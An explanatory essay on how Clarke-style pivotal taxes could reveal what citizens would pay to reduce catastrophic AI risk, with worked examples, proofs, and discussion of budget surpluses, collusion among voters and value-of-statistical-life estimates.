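# Using vote-linked taxes to learn what citizens would pay to reduce catastrophic AI risk

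## Why citizens' valuation of lower AI risk is hard to learn

A demand-revealing mechanism is a rule for making a collective decision. Each citizen states how much money a public programme is worth to them, the government adds up the statements, and some citizens may owe a tax that depends on the total. The tax is designed so that each citizen does best by stating the true figure, whatever anyone else states. The American economist Edward Clarke published the best-known version in 1971, and economists call its tax the Clarke tax.

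Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. A government could try to lower it, for example by funding safety research or testing the most capable systems before their release. Such programmes cost money, and some delay products that people want. Whether a programme is worthwhile depends partly on how much citizens value the extra safety, which is hard to find out.

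### Lower risk as a public good

A baker can learn what bread is worth to people by setting a price and seeing who buys. Nobody can sell a lower chance of AI catastrophe this way, because a programme that reduces the chance protects everyone the catastrophe would have reached, including people who paid nothing. One person's safety also leaves no less for anyone else. Economists call something with these two properties a public good. The usual problem with public goods is free riding, which means letting others pay for something one benefits from anyway.

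Donations to AI safety organisations are a better measure of people's generosity than of what safety is worth to them. Suppose that $1,000 of safety research lowers the risk by an amount worth one cent to each of 300 million people. The research is worth $3 million in total, but a donor who considers only her own benefit gets one cent for her $1,000. Groves and Ledyard (1977) describe the general problem in *Optimal Allocation of Public Goods*. Under what they call a "naive government", each person orders and pays for as much of the public good as they like, and everybody benefits from the total. Each buyer compares the full cost of another unit with only their own small share of the benefit, so together they buy too little.

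AI companies have some commercial reason to make their systems safe. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. Competition generally pushes the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The model provider may invest too little, because it does not capture all the surplus its safety work creates. Tsoy has toxicity, malicious use and misinformation in mind. Any shortfall ought to be larger for a catastrophe, because most of the victims would not be customers of these companies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many harms from AI fall on third parties.

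*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that preparing for a range of AI scenarios benefits many parties, while the costs fall on whoever must slow development, narrow a deployment or pay for standby capacity. Safety research has the same problem, because competitors can use the results. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls such research "essentially a public good" and considers funding it through public grants and compulsory insurance. So a market price for AI safety, where one exists, reflects what customers will pay for their own protection, but not how much everyone else values AI safety.

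### Asking people directly

The remaining option is to ask people their willingness to pay, which is the most money a person would give up to have a programme rather than go without it. Someone who would take the programme at $120 but refuse it at $121 has a willingness to pay of $120. This figure depends on her income and her beliefs about AI, and it doesn't measure what she ought to pay.

Suppose a programme costs $240 and is worth $120 to Ana, $100 to Ben and $60 to Chloe, the three citizens. Its total value to them is $280, so together they would be $40 better off with it. The government does not know how much each citizen values the programme, so it asks them.

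Suppose each citizen must pay whatever they state, provided that the stated amounts cover the cost. If Ana expects the other two to be honest, she can state $80. The total is then exactly $240, so the programme goes ahead and she saves $40. Ben and Chloe can reason the same way. If all three understate their true values by a quarter, the total is $210 and the programme fails, although it was worth more than it cost.

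Now suppose the government has already fixed a bill of $80 each, and the statements only decide whether the programme goes ahead. Ana gains $40 if it does. Her bill stays the same whatever number she states, so she has reason to state $1,000 or even $10,000. Ben gains $20 and has the same reason to exaggerate. Chloe would lose $20, so she states zero. The total now depends mostly on who exaggerates most. If none of them expects a bill at all, even Chloe will overstate.

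A yes-or-no vote at a fixed bill removes the temptation to exaggerate, because voters don't state an amount. For the same reason, it doesn't measure how much each voter values the programme. Suppose the programme is now worth $200 to Ana, $70 to Ben and $60 to Chloe, and each would be billed $80. Ben and Chloe vote it down to avoid net losses of $10 and $20, and Ana misses out on a net gain of $120.

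*A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices* (Tideman and Tullock, 1976) cites Howard Bowen's 1943 result that majority rule is efficient if the intensity of voters' preferences is symmetrically distributed. There is reason to doubt that this condition holds for AI risk. If the programme goes ahead, people who think the danger is imaginary lose the amount of their tax bill, plus whatever they lose from slower AI. But people who take the danger seriously may value the programme at many times their bill, and a few may be willing to pay most of what they own for it.

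### From Samuelson to Tideman and Tullock

The economist Paul Samuelson set out the problem in 1954, as Pickhardt (2009) notes in *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"*. People facing the same price can buy different amounts of an ordinary good, but everyone gets the same amount of a public good. The right amount of a public good is therefore the one at which the total that citizens would pay for a little more equals the cost of providing it. Only the citizens know what they would pay, and Samuelson saw no decentralised price system that would get them to reveal it. A person who pretends to care less than they do can "snatch some selfish benefit", in a phrase that Groves and Ledyard quote from him. The Swedish economist Erik Lindahl had earlier proposed taxing people in proportion to what a public good is worth to them, which is the rule under which Ana understated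 her answer.

In 1961, William Vickrey showed how to remove the incentive to misreport valuations of private goods. In a Vickrey auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Because other people's bids set the price, a bidder who understates her valuation cannot make the item cheaper, and she may lose something she would gladly have bought. Vickrey also described a market scheme that pays each trader the net gain that their reported supply or demand brings to everyone else. The scheme runs at a deficit, which is why he thought it impractical, according to Groves and Ledyard. He did not discuss public goods.

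Clarke, a graduate student at the University of Chicago in the 1960s, did so without knowing of Vickrey's work. In Clarke's *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods* (1971), society fixes everyone's share of the cost before anyone states a value. In the simple yes-or-no case, a citizen pays an extra tax only if their statement changes the decision, and the tax equals the net loss that the change imposes on everyone else.

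*Remembering Ed Clarke* (Mannix, 2013) compares the ballots to cheques. Each resident of a river town writes one for what a new bridge is worth to them. If the total exceeds the cost, the town builds the bridge out of general revenue and cashes only a cheque large enough to change the decision by itself. The comparison is good, but under Clarke's rule the voter who wrote that cheque pays only the shortfall left by everyone else's, not the full amount. If the town cashed it in full, a voter who expected to tip the decision would write a smaller one. Suppose the bridge costs $10 million and everyone else's cheques total $9 million. The voter who tips the decision pays $1 million whether she wrote $2 million or $9 million, so she has no reason to misstate what the bridge is worth to her.

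According to Ike Brannon's obituary of Clarke for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, George Stigler, Clarke's adviser and later a Nobel laureate, refused him the doctorate because he was not convinced that the dissertation solved the problem. Clarke had a young family to support, so he left without the degree and went to work on price controls in the Nixon White House. Over the next few years, other economists came to understand his idea, and some pointed out to Stigler how the refusal would look if Clarke won a Nobel Prize for it. Chicago awarded him the doctorate in 1978. Samuelson had also doubted the idea, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Edward H. Clarke ’62*.

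Theodore Groves independently developed the same kind of rule in work that began in 1969. He asked how a large firm can get its divisional managers to report honestly to the centre, and worked out the whole family of payment rules that achieve this, including Clarke's. His 1977 paper with John Ledyard adds a version that, unlike Clarke's, balances the government's budget. They call it a possible solution to the free rider problem, but say in a footnote that they do not mean to suggest a government could put it straight into practice.

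Few economists noticed Clarke's paper until Nicolaus Tideman and Gordon Tullock explained it in 1976. They attributed the neglect partly to the idea, which runs against the instincts of welfare economists, and partly to Clarke's difficult writing. They also explained why it is in a voter's interest to state her true value. If she stays silent, the others decide and she owes no Clarke tax. By voting, she can change the outcome in return for a tax equal to the net loss that the others report. If she states her true value, she changes the outcome exactly when the change is worth the tax to her. If she understates it, she may miss a change worth more to her than the tax, and if she overstates it, she may pay more than the change is worth to her.

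### Free riding inside the mechanism and about it

Did Clarke, then, solve the free rider problem? The answer depends on where the free riding happens.

Free riding inside the mechanism means stating a false value in order to shift costs onto others or bend the decision. Clarke's rule takes away the gain from this for any voter who acts alone. (Organised groups are another matter: Tideman and Tullock concede that a coalition can still profit by exaggerating together.)

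Free riding about the mechanism means leaving others to get it adopted and make it work. The promotion problem is that everyone would benefit from adoption, so each person does best to let others campaign for it. The participation problem is that if joining is voluntary, people can stay out and still enjoy what the participants fund. The attention problem is that citizens who take part must study the question, but their own answer will almost never decide it, so they have little reason to do so. A proof that truthful bidding is each participant's best strategy does not solve any of these problems.

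Clarke recognised the attention problem near the end of the 1971 paper, where he grants that people would have little or no reason to spend effort working out their own preferences, because information about the benefits of a public good is itself a public good. He suggested that the government estimate demand for the many people with ordinary tastes, and that people with unusual tastes form groups to speak for them.

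Tideman and Tullock estimated that if Americans had used the process to settle the whole annual federal budget, all the Clarke taxes together would have come to about $2,000, or a thousandth of a penny per person. So the tax would burden voters very little, but they would also have little reason to think carefully about their answers, because on Tideman and Tullock's analysis the gain to a voter from reporting her demand accurately is about as small as the tax. The problem is probably worse for AI risk than for a bridge, because a resident knows roughly how often she would cross the river, but few people have any idea how far a testing programme would lower the chance of catastrophe.

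Later theory partly supports Samuelson on participation. *The Theory of Incentive Mechanisms and the Samuelson Critique* concludes that his pessimism about decentralised, spontaneous provision of public goods is correct when the population is large and the mechanism may not rely on assumptions about people's beliefs. A government that can tax does not need people to join voluntarily, but somebody must first persuade it to use the mechanism, which brings back the promotion problem. Critics of Clarke's approach press this point hardest, and they can find support in AI policy, where *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes actors who free-ride on one another's safety investments and cannot credibly commit to cooperate.

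### What researchers have tried on AI risk

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published trial of a Clarke tax on AI risk, and no published survey that asks citizens whether they would accept a risk-reducing programme at a stated cost. Economists have asked American adults how much they would want to be paid to give up generative AI tools for a month, but this measures a private benefit of AI and not the value of reducing its danger.

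The existing money figures come from calculation. The economist Charles Jones, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million value that US policymakers place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who decides on everyone's behalf. In its scenarios, the planner would give up at least 70 percent of yearly consumption to eliminate an immediate 10 percent risk of extinction. Both results follow from assumptions about how people value their lives, and neither involved asking anyone about an AI programme. Many households could not pay $100,000 even over several years, so a mechanism that might actually collect the money would probably produce lower figures.

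Pollsters have mostly asked the public about its priorities for AI without naming a price, as in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) and the seven-country survey experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. Evidence on how people behave when their answers affect their taxes has to come from other public goods and from the laboratory. Groves and Ledyard mention early experiments in which Vernon Smith ran a simpler version of their mechanism with small groups, who quickly reached the best outcome.

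## Calculating the Clarke tax

To calculate a Clarke tax, a government needs each citizen's bid and their share of the programme's cost. The steps below apply when the choice is whether to adopt a programme.

1. Fix the share of the cost that each citizen will pay if the programme goes ahead. The shares must add up to the full cost, and bidding starts only afterwards.
2. Collect a bid from each citizen, stating what the programme is worth to them in money.
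3. Subtract each citizen's cost share from their bid to get their net value. It is negative for anyone who would lose if the programme went ahead.
4. Add up the net values. Adopt the programme if the sum is positive, and reject it otherwise.
5. Leave out each citizen's net value in turn and check whether the decision changes. If it does, that citizen is pivotal.
6. Charge each pivotal citizen a tax equal to the net loss that the changed decision imposes on everyone else. To find it, add up the other citizens' net values and ignore any minus sign.

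The cost shares need not be equal. Clarke allowed society to assign them arbitrarily, as long as they do not depend on what people bid. If a citizen could lower her share by bidding less, she would have the same reason to understate as under Lindahl's rule. A citizen who makes no bid still owes her share if the programme goes ahead. Clarke treats her as if she had bid exactly that share, which makes her net value zero. Leaving a citizen out in step 5 also sets her net value to zero.

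Suppose an AI safety programme costs $1,000, or $200 for each of five citizens, who all bid truthfully.

| Citizen | Value | Net value | Sum of the others' net values | Decision without this citizen | Clarke tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $600 | +$400 | −$300 | Reject | $300 |
| Second | $350 | +$150 | −$50 | Reject | $50 |
| Third | $100 | −$100 | +$200 | Adopt | $0 |
| Fourth | $50 | −$150 | +$250 | Adopt | $0 |
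| Fifth | $0 | −$200 | +$300 | Adopt | $0 |

The net values add up to +$100, so the government adopts the programme, although three of the five citizens would vote against it. The first citizen pays $500 in total for something worth $600 to her, and the second pays $250 for something worth $350. Both end up $100 ahead because a pivotal supporter's gain is her own net value minus the others' net loss, which always equals the sum of everyone's net values.

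The other three citizens lose $100, $150 and $200, and nobody compensates them. Tideman and Tullock explain that if losers were compensated, anyone who expected to lose would overstate their loss. They point out that majority rule doesn't compensate losers either. Under both systems, people could vote to turn a neighbour's house into a park, so Tideman and Tullock expect citizens to want constitutional limits on what such votes can decide.

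### Why a lie never pays

The fifth citizen would lose $200 from the programme. The others' net values add up to +$300, so to stop it she would have to report a net value of −$300 or lower, which means claiming that the programme would do her at least $100 of harm even if it were free. She would then be pivotal and owe a $300 tax, which is more than the $200 loss she would avoid.

The second citizen cannot gain by bidding less than $350. If he bids $300, the sum is still positive and his tax is still $50, because the tax depends only on what the others report. If he bids $240, the sum falls to −$10 and the programme fails. He saves his $200 share and the $50 tax but loses a programme worth $350 to him, which leaves him $100 worse off.

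For the general proof, let v be a citizen's true net value, and let S be the sum of the net values everyone else reports, honestly or not. She cannot change S, and her bid only determines whether the programme goes ahead. The table shows her gain or loss in each case, after any Clarke tax.

| What the others would decide | Her result if the programme goes ahead | Her result if it fails |
|---|---|---|
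| Adopt (S is positive) | v | −S |
| Reject (S is zero or negative) | v + S | 0 |

In the first row, she pays S if her bid stops the programme. In the second, she gets v if her bid saves the programme, but she pays a tax equal to the others' net loss. In both rows, adoption is better for her than rejection by v + S. She should therefore want the programme whenever v + S is positive, and if she reports v, the government adopts it in exactly those cases.

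Overstating her value v changes her result only if it gets the programme adopted when it would otherwise have failed. This happens only when v + S is zero or negative, so she does no better than if she had told the truth, and usually worse. Understating v changes her result only if it stops the programme when v + S is positive, which leaves her worse off. An opponent who exaggerates her losses is understating v, so the same argument applies to her.

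In each case, the lie costs her the absolute value of v + S, which is also what the whole group loses if the others were honest. *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting* (Tideman and Plassmann, 2016) traces this property to Vickrey's auction.

A truthful bid is only weakly best, meaning no other bid does better but many do equally well. The first citizen would have got the same result from any bid above $500, and the second from any bid above $250. The third, who values the programme at $100, could have bid $1 or $190 with the same result. In a large population most bids change nothing, so researchers can learn how people actually bid only by running experiments.

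The proof also assumes quasilinear preferences, meaning that a dollar matters equally to a person however much they have already paid. In *A fair pivotal mechanism for nonpecuniary public goods*, Pivato (2011) considers this assumption unrealistic for public goods that affect people's well-being rather than their income.

### Choosing the size of the programme

A government can usually choose among more than two options, such as funding all, half or none of a programme. Tideman and Tullock extend the rule to such cases. Each citizen states a value for every option, and the government picks the option with the highest total net value. A citizen's tax is the total amount by which the others are worse off with the winning option than with the one they would have chosen without her.

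Suppose a half-size programme costs $500, or $100 each, and the five citizens value it at $370, $220, $70, $20 and $0.

| Citizen | Net value of half size | Net value of full size | Choice without this citizen | Clarke tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +$270 | +$400 | No programme | $90 |
| Second | +$120 | +$150 | Half size | $0 |
| Third | −$30 | −$100 | Half size | $0 |
| Fourth | −$80 | −$150 | Half size | $0 |
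| Fifth | −$100 | −$200 | Full size | $20 |
| Sum | +$180 | +$100 | | |

The half-size programme wins. A yes-or-no vote on the full programme would have passed it, even though the half-size one is better. The fifth citizen now affects the result even though neither version is worth anything to her. Without her, the others would choose the full programme, which is worth $300 to them in total, compared with $280 for the half-size one. She pays the $20 difference and avoids a further loss of $100.

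Clarke's 1971 paper covers programmes of any size. If the government buys AI testing by the day, for example, each citizen states what each further day is worth to them, and the government keeps buying until the total value of one more day has fallen to its cost. Clarke divides each citizen's bill into two parts. The fixed charge is her assigned share of the cost of the days that the government would have bought had she stated nothing. The variable charge depends on how she changes the number of days. For each extra day she causes the government to buy, she pays its cost minus what everyone else together would pay for it. If she causes the government to buy fewer days, she gets a rebate smaller than the share she would have paid for those days.

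### Groves's family of rules

Clarke's rule is a special case of Groves's, which gives each citizen two payments, either of which may be negative. She receives S, the sum of the others' net values, if the programme goes ahead. She also receives an amount h whether or not it goes ahead, and h may depend on the others' bids but not on hers.

Her total gain is v + S + h if the programme goes ahead and h if it doesn't. The difference is still v + S, so reporting her true value is her best strategy for the same reason as before. Since her bid cannot change h, the government can choose h freely without affecting what she should report.

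Green and Laffont (1977), in *On the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, examine the simplest version, in which h is zero. In the five-citizen example, the first two citizens would pay $300 and $50, as under Clarke's rule. The other three would receive $200, $250 and $300, so the government would pay out $400 more than it collected. In general, this net payout equals the programme's total net value multiplied by one less than the number of citizens. If 100 million people each had an average net value of $1, it would be about $10 quadrillion, far more than the world economy produces in a year.

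Clarke's rule avoids this by how it sets h. If the others would adopt the programme without her, h is −S, which takes back the subsidy. If they would reject it, h is zero. *Partial Equilibrium Approach to the Free-Rider Problem* (Green, Kohlberg and Laffont, 1976) calls this version the pivotal mechanism. The mechanism never pays a subsidy, and total taxes cannot exceed half the sum of the net values, counting negative values as positive. In the example, this limit is $500 and the taxes total $350.

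Green and colleagues also point out that nobody would rather abstain and leave the decision to the others, because the tax is never more than the changed decision is worth to the person who pays it. If a government lowered h to raise more money, some citizens might prefer to abstain. Abstainers still owe their share of the project's cost, however. The third citizen has no reason to abstain, but she would gladly leave the scheme altogether, because it is about to charge her $200 for something worth $100 to her.

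Laffont and Green (1977) proved in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods* that if a rule gives each person a best strategy whatever the others do, and always produces the efficient decision, then it is a Groves rule, though it may not look like one. A government that is unhappy with every choice of h must therefore give up one of these two properties.

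### The expected tax in a large population

A Clarke tax can exceed the cost share in a group of five, but in a whole country a typical citizen should expect a tiny tax, whose size can be estimated with a short calculation.

Suppose a citizen has a positive net value v, and the other citizens' net values are independent, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. With N citizens, their sum S follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of about σ√N. Near the centre, the chance that S lies within a given one-dollar interval is about 0.4/(σ√N), where 0.4 is the peak height of the standard bell curve.

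The citizen is pivotal if S lies between −v and zero. The probability of this is v times 0.4/(σ√N). Within so narrow a range every value of S is about equally likely, so if she is pivotal, she pays v/2 on average. Multiplying the two gives

expected tax ≈ (v²/2) × 0.4/(σ√N).

With v and σ both at $1,000 and N at 100 million, σ√N is $10 million. Her chance of being pivotal is 1 in 25,000, her average tax if she is pivotal is $500, and her expected tax is 2 cents. Her expected gain from bidding is also 2 cents, because a pivotal citizen gets a decision worth v to her and pays half of v on average. (What this means for the attention people will give to their bids is a problem for adoption.)

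This is much more than Tideman and Tullock's thousandth of a penny because their citizens were setting the size of a budget, which each voter shifts only slightly. On a yes-or-no question, a single bid will occasionally decide whether the whole programme goes ahead.

The expected tax grows with the square of v, so it rises steeply for people with strong preferences. A citizen in the same population with a net value of $100,000 has a 1 in 250 chance of being pivotal and an expected tax of $200. If she is pivotal, her average bill is $50,000. The government would have to collect such bills from the people who fear AI most.

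The 2 cents is close to a maximum because it assumes that net values average zero. Green and colleagues found that the expected tax falls much faster if the average is anything else. If the average is $1, the sum is about $100 million, ten standard deviations from zero, and the chance that one ordinary citizen changes the outcome is negligible. They still treat the zero case as the important one in practice, because a planner who knows that the average is well above or below zero already knows the right decision.

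A citizen usually doesn't know the average. If she thinks it could easily be $100 above or below zero, the sum could be $10 billion either way, and her expected tax is only about 1/500 of a cent. A figure this small seems more realistic for AI risk than 2 cents, because one serious accident could raise nearly everyone's valuation at once.

### The leftover money

In the five-citizen example, the government collects $1,350 for a programme that costs $1,000. If it burned the extra $350, the five citizens would together be $250 worse off than with no programme, because the programme's net value is $100.

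Returning the money to the citizens, say $70 each, would give the fourth citizen a reason to lie. If he bids $0 instead of his true $50, the programme still goes ahead, and the taxes on the first two citizens rise to $350 and $100. Everyone's refund rises to $90, so he gains $20. But if the third citizen also bids $0, the sum of net values falls to −$50 and the programme fails.

No choice of h avoids the problem. Leonid Hurwicz, Green and Laffont, and Mark Walker all published proofs of this in the mid-1970s, according to *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility* (Green and Laffont, 1979). Suppose there are only two citizens. If the programme fails, each receives only their own h, so the two amounts must cancel for the budget to balance. The first citizen's h depends only on the second citizen's bid. If the first citizen changes her bid and the programme still fails, her h stays the same, so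 the second citizen's h must too. The same reasoning applies when the second citizen changes his bid, so both amounts are fixed and always add up to zero. But if the programme goes ahead, each citizen also receives the other's net value. These values add up to a positive sum, which the government has to find elsewhere.

Tideman and Tullock were willing to waste the tax revenue or give it to people who have no vote, and they suggested that two communities could swap their surpluses. Clarke described a refund equal to the revenue the government expects to collect, set before anyone bids so that no bid can change it. The government would still have to absorb any difference between its forecast and what it collected.

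Better cost shares would also shrink the surplus. If the government had known the five values in advance, it could have set shares of about $545, $318, $91, $45 and nothing. Nobody would then lose from the programme, so nobody would be pivotal and there would be no tax. Tideman and Tullock proposed hiring an official to set the shares and cutting his pay by some multiple of the Clarke taxes. He could use statistical estimates of what people value, but not a citizen's own earlier bids, because that would lead people to bid low to get a smaller share next time.

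In a large population, the government can divide the money equally among everyone. Tideman and Tullock thought this would cause minimal distortion with more than about 100 voters. Green and colleagues found that when net values average zero, total revenue grows only with the square root of the population, at about 0.2 × σ√N. For the 100 million citizens above, that is $2 million, or 2 cents each. They also asked whether equal refunds would tempt people to lie to raise other people's taxes. The possible gain from lying and the possible loss from tipping the decision the wrong way both shrink as the population grows, but they found that the loss matters more, so a citizen's best answer approaches the truth.

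The refunds are worth making even at 2 cents per person, because the programme's expected benefit is also small when the decision is this close. On the same assumptions, adopting the programme only when the sum of net values is positive is worth about $4 million more, on average, than never adopting it. Destroying $2 million instead of refunding it would cancel half of that gain.

With refunds, however, whether a truthful bid is a citizen's best strategy depends on what the others do. Green and colleagues' result depends on what citizens believe about one another's bids. Their proof that the government will almost certainly make the right decision also assumes that net values are distributed symmetrically. This is close to Bowen's condition, which AI risk may well not meet, so the proof is most reliable in cases where a government has little need of a Clarke tax.

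Fryxell's objection, in *A Solution to the Public Good Provision Problem*, is that people may have to pay under Clarke's rule even if the government provides nothing. Suppose the fifth citizen sells AI products that the programme would delay, and would lose $150 even before paying her share. Her net value is then −$350, the sum falls to −$50 and the programme fails. All three opponents are now pivotal, and they pay taxes of $50, $100 and $300. The incentives are sound, since each opponent pays less than they would have lost from the programme, but an official would struggle to explain the bills. Fryxell proposes a modified rule under which nobody pays unless the government produces something. This rule comes close to balancing the budget in large populations.

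### Collusion

The proof that a citizen cannot gain by lying applies only to a citizen acting alone. Suppose that the third and fourth citizens in the original example agree to report net values of −$1,000 each. The sum is now −$1,650 and the programme fails. If either of them is left out, the sum is −$650 and the programme still fails, so neither is pivotal and neither pays any tax. They avoid losses of $100 and $150, and the group loses a programme with a net value of $100.

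Supporters can do the same with smaller lies. If the first two citizens both bid $700, each of them gives the programme enough support to pass without the other. It goes ahead as before, but they no longer pay their taxes of $300 and $50.

A ban on negative bids would stop the two opponents from gaining by overstating their losses. They could still defeat the programme by both reporting a net value of −$200, the lowest allowed, but each would then be pivotal and owe $150. That is more than the third citizen would lose from the programme and exactly as much as the fourth would. The ban would also prevent anyone the programme would really harm, such as the seller of AI products, from reporting that harm.

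Green and Laffont proved that no Groves rule is safe from collusion. Even if the government worried only about groups of one size, such as pairs or groups of ten, no choice of h would make truthful reporting the best strategy both for individuals and for every group of that size. The exception is a group the government knows about in advance, which it can treat as a single bidder.

Colluding is risky, though, because the partners have to guess what everyone else will bid. Suppose the first citizen's net value is $1,900 instead of $400. The two opponents still defeat the programme with their reports of −$1,000, but each of them is pivotal and owes $850. A partner can also free-ride on the agreement. If the first citizen's value is $400 and the third citizen reports her true −$100, the programme still fails and she pays nothing, while the fourth citizen owes $250. A secret ballot would make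 such promises hard to check.

Tideman and Tullock suspected that their process is less open to collusion than most voting methods. When citizens choose a programme's size, each colluding member's gain grows with the square of the number of other members in the group and the square of the gap between how much members value the programme and what they have to pay. Accurate cost shares therefore reduce the gains from collusion as well as the surplus.

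A large population gives some further protection. Green and Laffont showed that for a group of any given size, the expected gain from cheating falls towards zero as the population grows. They also found that the best lie is for each of the group's n members to report about n times the group's average net value. This makes even small groups powerful. If each of 100 people with a net value of $1,000 reports $100,000, the group adds $10 million to the sum instead of $100,000. With the 100 million citizens considered earlier, $10 million is one standard deviation of the sum, enough to turn a rejection into an adoption about one time in three. Each member has roughly a 1 in 400 chance of owing a tax, which averages $50,000, but still gains about $200 on average after tax.

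So the protection is weak when the decision is close, but it improves when citizens clearly lean one way. To overturn an average net value of −$10, the group would need about 1,000 such members, each claiming $1 million. A government could refuse bids that large or demand proof that the bidder could pay. But some citizens may honestly value a lower risk of extinction at everything they own, and their bids would look much like the group's.

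## Setting the programme, the payment and the size of the risk reduction

The five citizens in the earlier example each knew what the AI safety programme was worth to them. Real citizens can't work this out until they know what they would be buying. The government therefore has to settle the details before anyone bids, and those details can change the bids a great deal.

### What citizens need to know

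Citizens need a specific programme to bid on, because "more AI safety" is too vague. Suppose the government proposes a national institute to test the largest AI models before their release. It would run for ten years and cost $2.5 billion a year, or $10 a year for each of 250 million adults. The government claims that the institute would lower each person's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe during those ten years by 0.01 percentage points, for example from 1 percent to 0.99 percent.

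The institute might also catch models that help criminals commit fraud, and citizens would reasonably include this benefit in their bids. The total would then be the right figure for deciding whether to build the institute, but it would overstate what citizens would pay to reduce catastrophic risk alone. To isolate that amount, the government could describe two versions of the institute that differ only in how much they reduce catastrophic risk, and compare the bids.

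The description must also define what counts as a catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, count only events that kill at least 5 billion people. Someone who mainly fears that a few companies will gain permanent control of the economy would bid very little to prevent deaths on that scale, but would bid more if the institute also guarded against the loss of political power.

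A promise to "halve the risk" would mean different things to different people. A citizen who puts the risk at 10 percent would expect a cut of 5 percentage points, and one who puts it at 0.02 percent would expect a cut of 0.01 points. Stating the cut in percentage points avoids this, although some people won't believe the official figure. Whoever chooses that figure would also have a lot of influence over the bids, since citizens who believe the figure should bid about twice as much for a cut twice as large.

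The government should say when the protection begins and whether it depends on other countries. A national limit on training large models would achieve less if developers could move abroad, so citizens might bid much more for a limit that takes effect only once other governments agree to it too.

The form of payment matters more as the sums grow. Most people who could pay $10 a year for ten years could also pay $100 at once. If the bill were $10,000, many could pay only in instalments. A tax is a better choice than making AI companies pay for the tests and letting them raise their prices, because Clarke's rule needs cost shares that are fixed before the bidding. With higher prices, nobody would know their share in advance, and people could reduce it by buying less.

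### Bids on a delay

A one-year pause in training the largest models would cost the government little, so each citizen's cost share could be close to zero. The main drawback for citizens would be a longer wait for whatever the models would have brought them, such as higher incomes or new medicines. A patient who hopes AI will help find a cure might pay to prevent the pause. Her bid would then be negative even if her cost share were zero, and the government has to accept such bids to learn what the pause is worth.

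A pause could also lead to deaths by delaying medical advances. Suppose advances from AI would lower the average person's annual chance of dying by 0.02 percentage points. A one-year pause would forgo one year of that reduction, so it would have to lower the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.02 points to save more lives than it lost. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) cites his earlier finding that fairly large risks from AI can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality.

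People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether they would pay for a programme or pay to prevent it. *The Economics of p(doom)* compares a world without transformative AI, meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work, with one in which it either kills everyone at once or raises economic growth to 30 percent a year. In the baseline case, a planner acting for everyone would accept the gamble only if the chance of extinction were below 0.28 percent. This threshold depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If doubling consumption adds the same benefit however rich people already are, the planner would accept a chance of up to 45 percent. These figures are for giving up the technology permanently. A delay should be easier to justify because it only postpones the gains, but two citizens who both put the risk at 5 percent could still disagree about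 whether it is a benefit or a loss.

### The value of a statistical life

Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life, which is the amount each person would pay divided by the reduction in their risk.

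Researchers can estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or by observing what they spend on smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. American agencies mainly use the wage evidence. According to Shulman and Thornley, the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

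To value a safety programme, multiply the value of a statistical life by the cut in each person's risk. At $10 million, this gives:

| Cut in each person's risk of death | Value per person | Total for 330 million Americans |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 points (1 in a million) | $10 | $3.3 billion |
| 0.01 points | $1,000 | $330 billion |
| 0.1 points | $10,000 | $3.3 trillion |
| 1 point | $100,000 | $33 trillion |

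The testing institute would therefore be worth about $1,000 to an average adult, ten times the $100 it would cost over the decade. It would still be worthwhile if it achieved only a tenth of the claimed reduction in risk.

The last row is less reliable because the $10 million figure comes from people who take small risks for modest sums. It is a rough guide to what they would pay to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, but a much weaker guide to what they would pay to avoid a 1 in 10 chance, for which the same multiplication gives $1 million. Paying more than a year's income could still be reasonable, because the money buys a better chance of living another 40 years or so.

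### Three calculations of what safety is worth

Jones begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, which threatened to kill about 0.3 percent of people. Americans responded by cutting their economic activity by nearly 4 percent of GDP. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least as large, so Jones asks how much is worth spending to reduce it.

In the model, a typical person gives up part of their income each year until the danger arrives, after which humanity either dies out or survives. Some of the risk can't be removed at any price, and each further dollar removes less of the rest. In symbols,

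remaining risk = δ × [(1 − φ) + φ(1 − ξ)ⁿ],

where n is total spending, measured in years of GDP, and the table explains the other letters. Because nobody knows the right values, Jones also runs 10 million simulations that draw them at random from wide ranges.

| Assumption | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending (δ) | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of the risk that money could remove (φ) | 50% | 0 to 100% |
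| Share of that part removed by spending one year's GDP (ξ) | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

In the baseline case, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. The average across the simulations is 8.1 percent. Spending at least 1 percent is best in 65 percent of them, and spending nothing is best in 33 percent, mostly because the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it. Jones gives no weight to future generations in any of these results.

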